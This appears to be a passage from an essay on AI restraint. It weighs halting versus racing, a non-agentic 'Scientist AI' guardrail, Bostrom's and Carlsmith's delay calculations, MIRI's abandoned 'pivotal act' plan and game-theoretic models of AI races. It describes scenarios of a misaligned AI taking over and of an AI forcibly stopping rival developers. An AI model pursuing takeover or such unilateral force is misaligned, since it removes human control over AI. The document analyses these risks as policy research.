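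Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is worse for safety research. If a race makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a test comes back positive. Their argument supports going slowly and being able to stop, which is what conditional restraint is meant to provide. They want states to pursue international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, instead of racing.

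They also give a reason why the conditions might take a long time to meet. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- a misaligned AI takes over;
- somebody uses an aligned AI to dominate the world;
- a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting there first;
- rapid disruptions pile up until society breaks down;
- people hand over power to AI systems little by little.

Solving alignment would by itself remove only the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI. The other risks call for changes in laws, treaties and habits, which happen slowly. A developer with a perfect alignment method might therefore still have good reason to wait.

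### Stopping only the agents

The argument about build decisions concerns superhuman agents, so taken strictly, it gives no reason to stop building AI that doesn't act on the world.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has built a research programme on this distinction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part of the system generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to work out how probable each answer to a question is. The training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the correct probabilities, whereas with current AI it seems to make deception more likely.

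Even a forecast can influence events. An election prediction, for example, may affect how people vote if they believe it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect. They suggest the system could speed up scientific research, help people build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

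Carlsmith describes a related proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering development as well as stopping it, but suspects that people would have to give up more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes.

MIRI's account of goals directly challenges these proposals. To finish a long project in an unpredictable world, an AI has to foresee obstacles and keep finding ways around them, and MIRI thinks this is essentially what pursuing a goal means. If so, an AI without agency would be no good at the long, difficult tasks people most want AI for. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can propose hypotheses and design experiments by calculating probabilities, without having goals. Both sides could be partly right, since a research programme needs somebody to persist for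 years, but the human scientists could do that.

It would be harder to keep the system from becoming part of an agent. Suppose a user asks a good predictor which action is most likely to make a company profitable, has a short program carry out the answer, and repeats the question every minute. The predictor still has no goals, but together with the program it behaves much like an agent. A ban on agents would have to cover this kind of use, which companies would have strong commercial reasons to try.

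Bengio and others later gave a more formal argument for such a system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), with a safety bound and a discussion of what a concrete design would require. If such a system worked, people could get much of what they want from advanced AI without building superhuman agents. They would then give up much less by banning agents, and a halt to all advanced AI would be much harder to justify.

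### What waiting costs

So far the only downside of a halt has been the loss of some unspecified benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to quantify that loss. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill her, but who will die of the disease if she waits too long.

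His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 per cent if people gained only 20 extra years.

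The more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay for people now alive is usually a few years at most, because they keep dying while researchers make AI safer. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, since very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice is never to launch, which is close to what MIRI believes about present methods.

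Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but uses different numbers. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a rate of 0.75 per cent. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1 per cent a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both risks, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the background risk.

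Suppose that a year's delay cuts the risk from AI by 2.5 percentage points. That is more than 0.75 and more than 0.1, so the delay pays both for people now alive and for civilisation. If it cuts the risk by only 0.3 points, it still pays for civilisation, but the average person is more likely to die during the year than to be saved by the extra safety. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the chances of surviving to enjoy a safe superintelligence are:

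| | Launch now | Wait a year, AI risk falls 2.5 points | Wait a year, AI risk falls 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person alive today | 80.0% | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| Civilisation | 80.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% |

A higher starting risk also strengthens the case for delay. Someone who dies during the delay loses only the chance of a good outcome, and that loss is smaller when a good outcome is less likely. If the starting risk is above about 60 per cent, even a cut of 0.3 points makes the delay worthwhile for the average person. At MIRI's 90 per cent, a cut of less than 0.1 points would be enough.

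These calculations assume that everyone stops for the whole year and that a safe superintelligence removes the background risks at once. They leave out the value of the year of ordinary life people would have while waiting. They use one death rate for everybody, although a 90-year-old has much more to lose from a delay than a child. Carlsmith adds that the background risks may fall during the delay if weaker AI tools improve medicine, or rise if those tools make biological weapons easier to produce. The result depends mostly on how fast safety research would reduce the risk from AI, which nobody knows.

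Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which he gets by spreading 40 remaining years of life evenly. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and for a delay of a few years he seems to be right, since 0.75 per cent of people die in a year. The difference is large enough to change whether it is better to launch now or wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. The average person then does best with an immediate launch at Bostrom's rate, but at Carlsmith's rate does best with a wait of about ten years, and civilisation with a wait of about 29.

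Carlsmith's larger objection is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. He calls ignoring future people in this context a glaring moral omission. Bostrom had planned a second analysis aimed at reducing existential risk but set it aside, and he warned readers of the forum version that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. One critic in the discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read it as such a case, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

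For many settings of his models, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The pause would come after training, when researchers can study the actual system, but that is too late if the system is already dangerous to run in a laboratory.

Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for at least several years, and perhaps much longer. But he thinks some advocates set the bar for resuming too high when they ask for formal proof or near-total consensus, because the risk of other existential catastrophes continues while each extra year of research may add less. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a 75-year halt would carry about a 7 per cent chance of such a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 90 per cent should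 accept that in return for a safe design, but for someone who puts it at 5 per cent, the halt would be more dangerous than building now.

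## The view that the difficulty has only been moved

Somebody has to get every capable developer to observe a halt, whether it lasts five years or seventy-five. Some people think this would be at least as hard as aligning a superhuman agent, and that relying on build decisions therefore only moves the difficulty.

### Recognising the danger and agreeing to stop

The checkpoint before creation works only if people recognise a dangerous AI before they build it and cooperate so that nobody builds it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both assumptions.

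Recognition is difficult partly because research doesn't advance steadily. A breakthrough can improve AI a great deal in a short time, so a regulator can't infer much about the next year from several uneventful ones. Developers also have to agree that there is a danger. If one laboratory realises its next system is dangerous and stops work on it, its rivals will probably carry on unless they reach the same conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues point out that even now, leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

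This disagreement makes cooperation harder, because a company that profits from AI has a reason to play down a risk that nobody can prove. If ten developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger, the chance of all ten recognising it would be only about 35 per cent. A government can stop all the developers in its own country once it recognises the danger itself, but if they are in different countries, several governments would have to be convinced at about the same time.

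Swoboda and colleagues cite the response to a March 2023 open letter as evidence that developers won't cooperate. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for a six-month pause in AI development. None of the leading laboratories joined, and they went on to build more powerful models and give them access to the internet. Since the laboratories wouldn't pause while the profits were still small, Swoboda and colleagues see no good reason to expect them to behave responsibly when much more is at stake.

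The letter is weaker evidence about a treaty or a law. It had no legal force, so a company that paused couldn't be sure its rivals would too. Its failure shows that asking companies to pause isn't enough, which few advocates of restraint would deny.

### Five conditions for failure

*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, offers a more general reason for pessimism. It lists five conditions which, when they hold together, are supposed to make a coordination failure very hard to escape:

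1. There are several independent actors.
2. Each chooses whether to hold back or go ahead, and going ahead harms the others.
3. Each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do.
4. All of them would be better off if they all held back.
5. Practical obstacles make an agreement difficult to enforce.

The paper's main example is the working week. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would cut it to 15 hours by the end of the century. Productivity has since risen about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice as long as he expected. A firm that used higher productivity to send its staff home early would lose business to a rival that used it to produce more. An AI laboratory that spends an extra year on safety could lose out in the same way.

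*The Tragedy of Productivity* rates AI as a much harder case than nuclear weapons or climate change. The same technology has civilian and military uses, newcomers can enter the field cheaply, nothing else offers the same benefits, and governments want AI for both economic and military reasons. It also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons.

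Some of these ratings are open to dispute. Entry is cheaper for those copying or adapting an AI model than for those training the most advanced one, which still depends on a specialised supply chain. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, questions whether the third condition has to hold, because a country that expects its rival to hold back may do best by holding back too. The drone example involves two countries already at war, which is among the worst settings for restraint.

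Working hours also give some grounds for hope. In industrialised countries they fell from over 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, although the decline had largely stalled by the 1970s. Research that the paper cites attributes most of the present difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation. So laws can hold back this kind of competition, at least partly and with some drawbacks.

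Partial success is worth much less with superhuman agents, because a country that refuses to build them is still exposed to the ones its neighbours build. By contrast, a country that shortens its working week gets the extra leisure even if its neighbours don't follow.

### Whether a treaty could be enough

One critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought its remedy was far too weak for the danger it described, like asking a homeowners' association for help with an impending drug cartel war. The critic argued that if AI really threatens everyone, only something like a world government, or a worldwide hunt for the people who know how to build it, would be on the right scale, and doubted that even those would work.

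The book's defenders answered that stopping one activity doesn't require a world government. A few major powers would have to agree to destroy any large data centre they can't monitor. Such an agreement would still be unlikely, but it would take far less effort than creating a world government. They added that a treaty could make stricter measures easier to propose later.

This reply reduces what governments have to agree on, but it relies on a threat of force that they would have to be willing to carry out. Bombing a data centre in a small country would be less dangerous than bombing one in China or the United States, which could start a nuclear war. Carlsmith accepts that an agreement may need such a threat in case cooperation breaks down, and he mentions the idea of putting approved data centres where other parties could easily attack them. He also warns that the more a plan depends on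 force, the greater the risk of a war between great powers.

Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the required effort to that of the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The comparison is good evidence that governments can make enormous efforts, but weaker evidence that rivals can cooperate, because the Allies didn't need Germany's consent.

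### The older plan

MIRI now campaigns for a treaty, but its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation was working on alignment.

By 2017, MIRI was describing a path on which alignment would come first and remove the need for a worldwide agreement. A developer would build an aligned system just capable enough to end the "acute risk period", the time in which somebody might build an AI that destroys the world. The system would take a decisive step, often called a pivotal act, to keep rivals from building dangerous AI. Humanity could then take its time over the harder questions, including how to align fully autonomous AI and what sort of future it wants.

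*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* says readers misunderstood this in two ways. Some thought MIRI meant to carry out the steps itself, when it was only describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well. Others read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. MIRI meant that developers should limit what the system could do, not that they should do as little alignment work as possible.

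The plan was attractive mainly because one careful team might carry it out without first persuading Washington and Beijing to trust each other. MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update that it had until recently placed much more hope in a solution based on alignment, because an international agreement seemed obviously difficult to reach and enforce. It did so even though the field had made little of the progress it needed.

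But the careful team had to get there first, with enough of a lead to stop everyone else. If several projects advanced at about the same speed, none would have that lead. Under the plan, rivals would still have had to hold back, but an AI would have forced them to.

### Why MIRI changed its mind

MIRI began a new programme of alignment research in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares wrote that it had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. After two years of looking for alternatives, MIRI turned to public communication and policy in 2023.

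MIRI's reasons concerned both sides of the comparison. On the technical side, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Those staff then found it more plausible that developers could build a catastrophic AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas, which would leave alignment researchers very little time.

On the political side, people were more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, opened a meeting there by asking attendees how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

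MIRI changed course without concluding that coordination had become easy. It thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. In a later newsletter, MIRI said it was more hopeful about agreements between governments, but only "relatively speaking". It was comparing two small chances of success, one of which had shrunk while the other had grown.

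The new evidence only partly supports this change. The language models were evidence that time was short, which matters a great deal if alignment takes a long time to solve, but they didn't show that alignment was harder than before. MIRI learned from a widely read American magazine article that the first political step, getting people to take the danger seriously, was easier than it had feared, but the article's readership didn't show that China would sign a treaty.

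Some people close to MIRI weren't persuaded. In a note to the update, MIRI colleague Lisa Thiergart said that MIRI's greater long-run advantage was in research. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to it, many of them with similar assumptions. Alignment might look hopeless until somebody drops a mistaken idea, much as physicists spent decades searching for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

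### The case that people are easier to coordinate

Some advocates of restraint think the older plan was wrong about which problem is harder. They point out that alignment is itself a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) relies on someone else (the agent) to act on their behalf, as shareholders rely on managers and voters rely on politicians. With AI, the principals are billions of people who disagree with one another, and the agent is a machine unlike any of them.

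Building such a machine leaves people's existing conflicts unsettled and adds a party to them that is more powerful and more alien than the others. Humans at least share an evolutionary history, need the same things to stay alive, and depend on one another. An AI may be able to modify itself, copy itself and link up with other systems until it is hard to say where one agent ends and another begins.

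These advocates also respond to the worry that some reckless company will always defy an agreement not to build a machine. They say that if people are too divided to make such an agreement, it is strange to expect them to agree on how to build the machine, what goals it should have and who should supervise it.

This is their best argument, but it doesn't apply to every version of the older plan. One laboratory could align an AI with its own intentions, which would require agreement only among its staff. Many people would find that outcome alarming, but it would be technically simpler than satisfying all of humanity. Shared biology also isn't enough to support the argument, since people have always had the same needs as their enemies and have often fought over them.

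Krueger goes further and thinks the difficulty was largely political from the start. He is a former Cambridge professor who now runs Evitable, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026), he said that many arguments about AI risk overemphasise technical failure. An AI might ruthlessly pursue something other than human welfare because its developers made a mistake, or because they built it to maximise profit and a company that built anything less ruthless would have gone out of business.

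He argues that even a perfect alignment method would leave companies under pressure to hand their decisions to AI, and that shareholders might sue managers who refused. If he is right, choosing restraint forces people to deal early with a political problem they would have faced anyway.

### Comparing the two problems

The two tasks differ in several respects, and neither is easier in all of them.

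| | Aligning a superhuman agent | Holding back together |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The agent pursues the intended goals, even when it could get away with pursuing others | Nobody builds such an agent |
| How many failures people can survive | Perhaps none, if nobody can stop the agent | Many breaches, as long as none of them produces an agent |
| Whether people can correct mistakes | Yes in weaker systems, perhaps not in this one | Yes, until somebody finishes an agent |
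| How well people understand the other party | Poorly, because nobody writes the agent's goals directly | Fairly well, though rivals hide their plans |
| How long the solution must last | As long as the agent and its successors operate | Until building is safe, or for ever |
| Who can work on it | Specialists, who can make progress alone and may get help from AI | Governments, companies and voters, who need their rivals' consent or the power to force them |

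Restraint seems to leave more room for mistakes than alignment does. Suppose a company secretly starts building a data centre for a forbidden training run. Inspectors might discover it from the electricity supply, a whistleblower might report it, or the run might fail. The company has broken the agreement, but nobody has died, and the other parties can respond. After a first serious mistake with a superhuman agent, there may be no chance to correct it.

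Alignment seems more tractable than worldwide restraint in that a single team can discover a method and publish it for everyone to use, while no team can bring about restraint alone. Carlsmith adds that restraint is an especially political problem, so large amounts of AI labour would probably help less with it than with alignment research. For instance, AI could design better monitoring equipment, but people would still have to agree to install it.

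Understanding the other party helps less than it seems to. American officials can predict Chinese officials much better than anyone can predict a superhuman agent, but they may predict that the Chinese will cheat. Understanding makes an agreement more likely only if each side has intentions the other would welcome.

Both an agreement and an aligned agent would be very hard to sustain over time. An agreement with a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 47 per cent chance (0.97²⁵) of lasting 25 years. An aligned agent would have to stay aligned while it learned and helped to design its successors. But it might want to preserve its own good intentions, whereas each new government would have to be persuaded again that restraint was worthwhile.

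The comparison is also a little artificial, because each route includes part of the other. Permanent restraint is the exception, but Carlsmith doesn't think it will be an option.

It may not matter much which problem is harder, because restraint can be worth attempting even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose alignment has a 10 per cent chance of success in a race and a 60 per cent chance if researchers have enough time, and that an attempt at restraint has only a 20 per cent chance of giving them that time. The overall chance of success with the attempt is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10, or 20 per cent, which is twice the chance without it.

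That changes if a failed attempt does damage. The campaign might take researchers away from alignment, or cause a backlash that makes later safety laws impossible. If a failed attempt cut the chance of success in a race to 5 per cent, and restraint had a 5 per cent chance of working, the overall chance would be about 8 per cent, which is worse than not trying. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but thinks it would be a mistake to abandon technical research for it, as some advocates propose. On these figures he seems to be right, because alignment research is useful whether or not restraint works.

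### An enforcer that needs aligning

An international body that could stop any laboratory in the world would itself be dangerous. Its founders would give it a purpose, but its leaders might come to care more about keeping their power, and might resist any attempt to remove them. People have much the same fears about a superhuman agent.

The resemblance is incomplete because the body would consist of people, and other people could question them, cut their budget or disobey them. As Rost argued, these checks depend on the two sides having comparable minds, and here both sides would be human. The checks would weaken if the body came to rely on AI for its surveillance and weapons, since an obedient AI might carry out orders that police officers or soldiers would refuse.

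Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about regulation within one country, where an agency can permit or forbid a technology without owning it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft. AI companies could likewise submit safety cases to a neutral regulator that kept their secrets, and continue to compete.

A neutral regulator would be much harder to find between countries. To get permission for its next system, the United States would have to show an international body how the system worked, and it would assume that any inspector with ties to China would pass the details on. China could then use them in a secret project. The countries could avoid this by pooling their research in one joint project, but whoever ran it would control the most advanced AI. Or one country could become strong enough to impose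 the rules on everybody else. Carlsmith thinks the lack of a neutral third party creates a lot of momentum towards solutions like these.

A similar problem is that a government would have to watch people very closely to be highly confident that nobody was secretly working on better algorithms. Carlsmith finds the prospect of such surveillance frightening, even with AI tools that protect privacy.

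Krueger agrees about the danger but thinks he can avoid most of it. He told Mattila that societies have three options. They can let people use AI as they like, monitor everything anyone does on a computer, or get rid of advanced AI and the means of producing it. He rejects monitoring because it would concentrate power and would probably fail anyway. He prefers the third option, in which governments would remove giant data centres, recent AI chips and the factories that make those chips. People would keep their ordinary computers and phones.

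Mattila thinks such controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, conflict with the spirit of the American constitution's protection of free speech, and favour the firms with the best political connections. Because the controls would limit basic freedoms, he wants their supporters to show first that a catastrophe is plausible.

Krueger's plan seems less intrusive than watching every computer, because there are far fewer chip factories than computers. But governments would have to keep checking that nobody rebuilt the factories, and better algorithms might eventually make ordinary chips dangerous. The plan would then need wider bans or closer surveillance, so it may postpone such surveillance without ruling it out.

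### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Restraint might also shift power between countries. Carlsmith describes several ways democracies could lose a lead in AI. They might regulate their own companies while authoritarian governments let theirs carry on, or an international pause might give those governments time to catch up. Sharing technical secrets with an international inspector could have the same effect. In the worst case, an authoritarian state could use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance.

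Carlsmith suspects that people who worry about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the risk of permanent dictatorship. Some of them think no dictatorship could be nearly as bad as extinction. Others think nobody could control a superintelligence anyway, so it hardly matters who builds it first. Carlsmith doubts that either argument makes the risk small enough to ignore.

The second argument holds only for someone who is nearly certain that alignment would fail. If a superhuman agent would escape from whoever built it, a democracy gains nothing by winning the race. But someone who gives alignment a 50 per cent chance of success has to care a lot about who would control the agent. An agreement that froze every country in its present position would protect an existing lead, though the countries behind might refuse to sign it for that reason.

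### Keeping the enforcer in check

To guard against abuse, Carlsmith suggests that the founders could divide oversight among several independent bodies, require them to work openly, and include sunset clauses, under which the body's powers lapse unless its members renew them.

Each of these measures has a drawback. Dividing oversight among several bodies makes it harder for any one of them to seize control. But if all of them have to approve a new system, any of them can block it, and restraint that was meant to be conditional may turn into a halt. If approval from any one is enough, developers will go to the most lenient. Openness is difficult when the evidence includes secrets that would help a rival. A sunset clause that protects the world from a permanent enforcer also gives every member a regular opportunity to leave.

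Another reply is that an unrestrained race will also concentrate power, because the company or government that wins could end up with abilities nobody else can match. Krueger told Mattila that even if humans keep control for a while, the owners of AI companies might hold all the power while nobody else can find a job. On this view, the fair comparison is between two kinds of concentrated power, and a treaty would at least limit one of them. Carlsmith adds that a pause could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Governments that don't believe misaligned AI is dangerous might still join, to stop a rival from seeking military supremacy.

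This makes the objection less decisive, but it doesn't favour every kind of restraint. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces the rules through military superiority gained through AI. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a strategy that could be used this way. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support.

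Such a coalition would face much the same difficulties as the careful team in MIRI's older plan. It would have to win the race, and its AI would have to be aligned well enough to trust with weapons. Everyone else would then have to trust the coalition. A voluntary agreement could work with a much weaker enforcer, provided the main rivals would rather hold back together than race.

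## What incentives developers and states face

How hard it is to get two rivals to hold back from building depends on what each would do if it were sure the other was holding back. If either would still build, an agreement needs penalties strong enough to deter it. If both would hold back, they mainly need to trust each other.

### Two games

Game theorists call the harder case a *prisoner's dilemma*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one to describe how supporters of a race see the choice facing countries such as the United States and China. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

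Suppose you run one of these countries. If your rival holds back, racing earns you 4 points instead of 3, and if your rival races, racing earns you 2 instead of 0, so racing is best whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, and you each get 2 points when you could each have had 3. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would help by making it better to hold back when the rival does, and a penalty of more than 2 points would make holding back best whatever the rival does.

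The easier case is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by staying if he expects his partner to stay, and by chasing a hare if he expects his partner to leave. Both staying and both leaving are stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by changing his choice alone. A hunter has no reason to abandon a partner he trusts, but a false rumour that his partner will leave could still lead him to chase a hare.

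Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that builds a superintelligence first may be destroyed by it along with everyone else, so cheating on a rival who is holding back could leave it worse off than holding back too. He also warns that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because if each government keeps saying that the other will obviously cheat, each gives the other a reason to cheat.

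Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move towards the same view by revising the scores. They think supporters of racing understate its dangers, so they lower the score for a race from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the first country to build very advanced AI could dominate the others, since a rival only slightly behind might steal the system, sabotage the project or remain strong enough to resist. They therefore lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for holding back together, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

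This is true only in a narrow sense. With the revised points, racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race. The revised game is on the border between the two types, and one more small cut in the reward for racing alone would make it a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which could justify such a cut.

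### A worked example

Carlsmith gives the example of two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If the rival does, the chance is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10 per cent.

To turn these risks into a game, you have to decide how good each surviving world would be. The values used here are illustrative and not Carlsmith's, and the same goes for all the results calculated from them. Extinction is worth 0 and a world order that your country leads is worth 1. An order that the rival leads is worth *v*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a shared order is worth the average of the two, (1 + *v*)/2. If both countries rush, each is first half the time. Your expected payoffs are then:

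| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 | 0.4 × *v* |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × *v* |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too for any *v* up to 1. If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back when 0.45 × (1 + *v*) is greater than 0.5, which is when *v* is above about 0.11. The game is a stag hunt above that value and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

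A *v* of 0.11 implies a very bleak view of the rival, in which life under its leadership is no better than a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of leading the world yourself and an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Some of the language about the race suggests such a view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of AI progress reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, as writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". But someone can strongly prefer an American-led order to a Chinese-led one and still put *v* well above 0.11.

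At *v* = 0.5, you get 0.675 if both hold back, 0.5 if you alone rush, 0.2 if the rival alone rushes, and 0.35 if both rush. Your best choice then depends on how far you trust the rival. If *p* is the chance that it holds back, holding back yourself pays when

0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*),

which means *p* has to be at least 46 per cent. You don't have to be sure of your rival, or even to think it more likely than not to hold back. The required trust falls to about 23 per cent if *v* is 0.8 and rises to 84 per cent if *v* is 0.2, so hostility makes restraint harder long before it turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections could help by raising your estimate of *p*.

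More rivals make this much harder. Suppose there are five, they decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the result by rushing. Holding back is better than rushing only if the chance that all five hold back is at least 46 per cent, so each has to be about 86 per cent likely to hold back. If each were 80 per cent likely, the chance of all five holding back would be only 33 per cent, and you would do better to rush.

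Rivals who watch one another don't decide independently, and the more correlated their choices are, the less reliable each one has to be. But there could be many more than five possible builders. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably never close to building it, though cheaper methods could put it within reach of more of them.

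Rendall and colleagues point out that even responsible developers will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may then decide for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten careful laboratories each make an honest estimate of the same risk, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to build.

The incentives can also favour restraint more than in a stag hunt. Carlsmith notes that if a second country's rush adds to the danger, slowing down may be the best choice even against a rival who rushes. Suppose that in the example both countries finish a superintelligence when both rush, and that the two projects fail independently. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. At *v* = 0.5 the shared order that follows is worth 0.75, so rushing against a rival who rushes is worth 0.15, while holding back is worth 0.2. Each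 country should then hold back whatever the other does. This result assumes that the first superintelligence doesn't prevent the second and that the two projects don't fail for the same reasons. Neither assumption is safe.

### When the players disagree about the danger

So far both countries have held roughly the same view of the risk. Suppose instead that one of them thinks its own superintelligence would cause extinction with probability *r*, and the other figures stay the same. At *v* = 0.5, if its rival holds back, rushing is worth 1 − *r* to it and holding back is worth 0.675, so it rushes whenever it puts its own risk below about 33 per cent. Even if restraint removed all danger, holding back would be worth only 0.75, so a country that put its own risk below 25 per cent would still rush.

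Such a country might sign a treaty. It would be in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting to cheat but still preferring mutual restraint to a race. On these figures, it would prefer restraint however safe it thought its own system would be, because it would still fear the rival's. But if it put the risk below 10 per cent whichever country built first, it would prefer the race, since restraint leaves a 10 per cent risk in the example. It would then not want any treaty that restrained both sides equally. Carlsmith says such actors fit neither game, because they rush whatever others do and don't want an agreement.

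One country that is certain to rush is enough to make the others rush too. A country that accepts the original 50 per cent risk gets 0.35 by rushing against such a rival and 0.2 by holding back, so it rushes, even though it thinks mutual restraint would be worth nearly twice as much.

Carlsmith takes much of his game theory from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three races, including an ordinary arms race and what she calls a suicide race. The ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma in which building weapons costs 1 unit and a player with more weapons takes all of the other's goods, worth 10. In the suicide race, anyone who builds destroys everything, so neither player has a reason to build, even if the other might.

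Her third race is between these extremes. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each expects to lose 6. If only one builds, it expects to lose 1 and the other loses 10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

In Grace's game, the players' incentives depend on the chance of doom. Below 45 per cent they are in an arms race, between 45 and 90 per cent they are in a stag hunt, and above 90 per cent neither should build even if the other does. (These thresholds follow from her payoffs, but she doesn't calculate them.) Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, and that human extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI, so we can infer little about real countries from the thresholds. But the game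 shows how two sensible people can disagree about the need for a treaty. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent would see a cheating problem that only penalties could solve, while someone who puts it at 60 per cent would see a misunderstanding that better communication might clear up.

### How carefully rivals race

Developers decide both whether to race and how many precautions to take along the way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced what became a standard model of the second decision.

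In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and 1 − *e* corresponds to *v* in the two-country example. When μ is high, skill matters more than recklessness, because the advantage a team gains by cutting corners is small compared with the differences in capability.

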